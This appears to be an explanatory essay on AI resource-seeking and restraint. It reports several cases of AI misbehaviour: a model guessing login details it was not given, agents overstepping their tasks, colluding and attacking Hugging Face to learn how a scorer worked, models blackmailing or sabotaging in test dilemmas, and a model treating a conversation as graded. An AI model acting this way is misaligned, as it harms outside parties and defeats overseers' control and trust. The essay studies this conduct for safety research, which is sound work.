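Training can also teach an AI to take things it shouldn't. Some of Anthropic's training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it the login details, and so rewarded it for getting past the screen in other ways. In later tests with similar screens, every Claude model tried to guess the details every time. Anthropic then checked its computer-use training tasks, found that about half either rewarded cheating or left room for it, and removed those from future training until it could fix them. Training could therefore accidentally teach an AI to grab resources, even if no general argument about instrumental goals is true.

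### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking ability. It intended them to work in isolation, but some were given impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

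The attack is a clear case of AI agents seeking access to outside infrastructure for an instrumental reason. Nobody had told them to get anything from Hugging Face. But OpenAI had asked them to hack something, so they were more likely to consider hacking as a solution than agents doing ordinary office work.

The agents also went further than they needed to. Within hours they could produce answers that, as METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This resembles the endless checking that Yudkowsky and Soares fear from AIs with satiable goals, although what these agents were uncertain about was a test score.

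The episode also casts doubt on calculations that treat agents' decisions as independent. One agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. If one departed superintelligence found a reason to return to Earth, it might similarly recruit others that would otherwise have stayed away. Most of the agents active on the board at its height joined the attack, so the fact that about 500 agents on the board didn't join isn't good evidence of restraint.

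METR can't say whether the agents would have stopped once they had achieved their goal, because activity fell after many of their runs ended and they may have run out of time. The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts because the transcripts were so long. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done anything worse. If a training run had rewarded this kind of cheating, developers might be able to prevent it by fixing the training. If not, the behaviour would be better evidence for instrumental convergence.

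### Does good behaviour carry over?

Present AI systems are trained to serve people, run on human hardware, and nearly always have a task that somebody gave them. A superintelligence that had left Earth might share none of these features. Its situation would also be unlike anything in its training, so it matters whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging another AI's work. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas so close to the test didn't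 reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits, so a developer who looked only at the original test could easily have thought the problem was solved.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training generalised better when the model learned from conversations in which an AI gave thoughtful advice to a person facing a dilemma. This training worked about as well on the original test with a twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved the results of a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These results make it more plausible that an AI could learn to respect people in ordinary conversations and keep respecting them in a very different setting.

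However, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on playing a familiar character. A superintelligence that no longer worked for anyone might stop playing that character too.

Models that learn from identical examples of behaviour can also adopt different values, depending on what they read beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found this by training models on documents about their intended values before showing them examples of how to behave. Suppose two AIs both learn to leave other people's property alone, one because it cares about the owners and the other because it obeys whoever is in charge. They might behave identically while someone was in charge of them, but only the first would have a reason to keep leaving property alone once nobody was.

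### Experiments that would tell more

To test whether an agent's goal can be fully satisfied, researchers could give it a task it can finish and offer it spare resources. They would learn more if they also varied how easily it could meet the goal. Parts of existing studies would be useful for this experiment. *PropensityBench* (2025) puts agents under increasing pressure, for example by reducing the processing power they have left from over 95% to under 1%. *Human Values Matter* (2026) distinguishes agents that take what they need to survive from agents that build up a surplus. *Instrumental Choices* includes a version in which the agent may take a shortcut but gains nothing by it, which helps show whether agents take things because they are useful.

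Suppose an agent's task needs either 100 or 400 units of computing power, and it could safely take up to 10,000 without anyone noticing. In a third version, the task needs 100 units but the agent never learns whether it has passed. Different kinds of goal would lead to different results:

| Agent's goal | Task needs 100 | Task needs 400 | Task needs 100, result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| To finish the task | Takes 100 | Takes 400 | Takes 100 |
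| To be certain it has finished | Takes 100 | Takes 400 | May take 10,000 |
| To have as much as possible | Takes 10,000 | Takes 10,000 | Takes 10,000 |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face resemble agents that want certainty. A test that always told agents their score would not reveal this problem, because agents that want certainty would look as easy to satisfy as agents that only wanted to finish.

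Szeider's experiment would also be more informative if the agents had something to take. Researchers could give them spare computing power, a budget and a way to contact people, then leave them alone for thousands of cycles. Repeating this with models that had less training as assistants would help to show how much of the agents' restraint came from that training. If those models also ignored the spare resources, that would be better evidence for a lasting separation than the same behaviour from a model trained to be helpful.

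Experiments on restraint have to account for agents that suspect they are being tested. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In a long simulated conversation with a distressed user, the model behaved well, but the tool's output suggested that it saw the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Researchers studying restraint could use similar tools to check whether an agent believed that its choices had real consequences.

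Researchers could train agents to respect property in ordinary office work and test them in less and less familiar settings, ending with a simulated space colony where nobody gives orders and the owners can't object. It would be evidence for a lasting separation if the agents kept respecting property while believing the setting was real, and evidence against one if they began taking things once they thought nobody was grading them.
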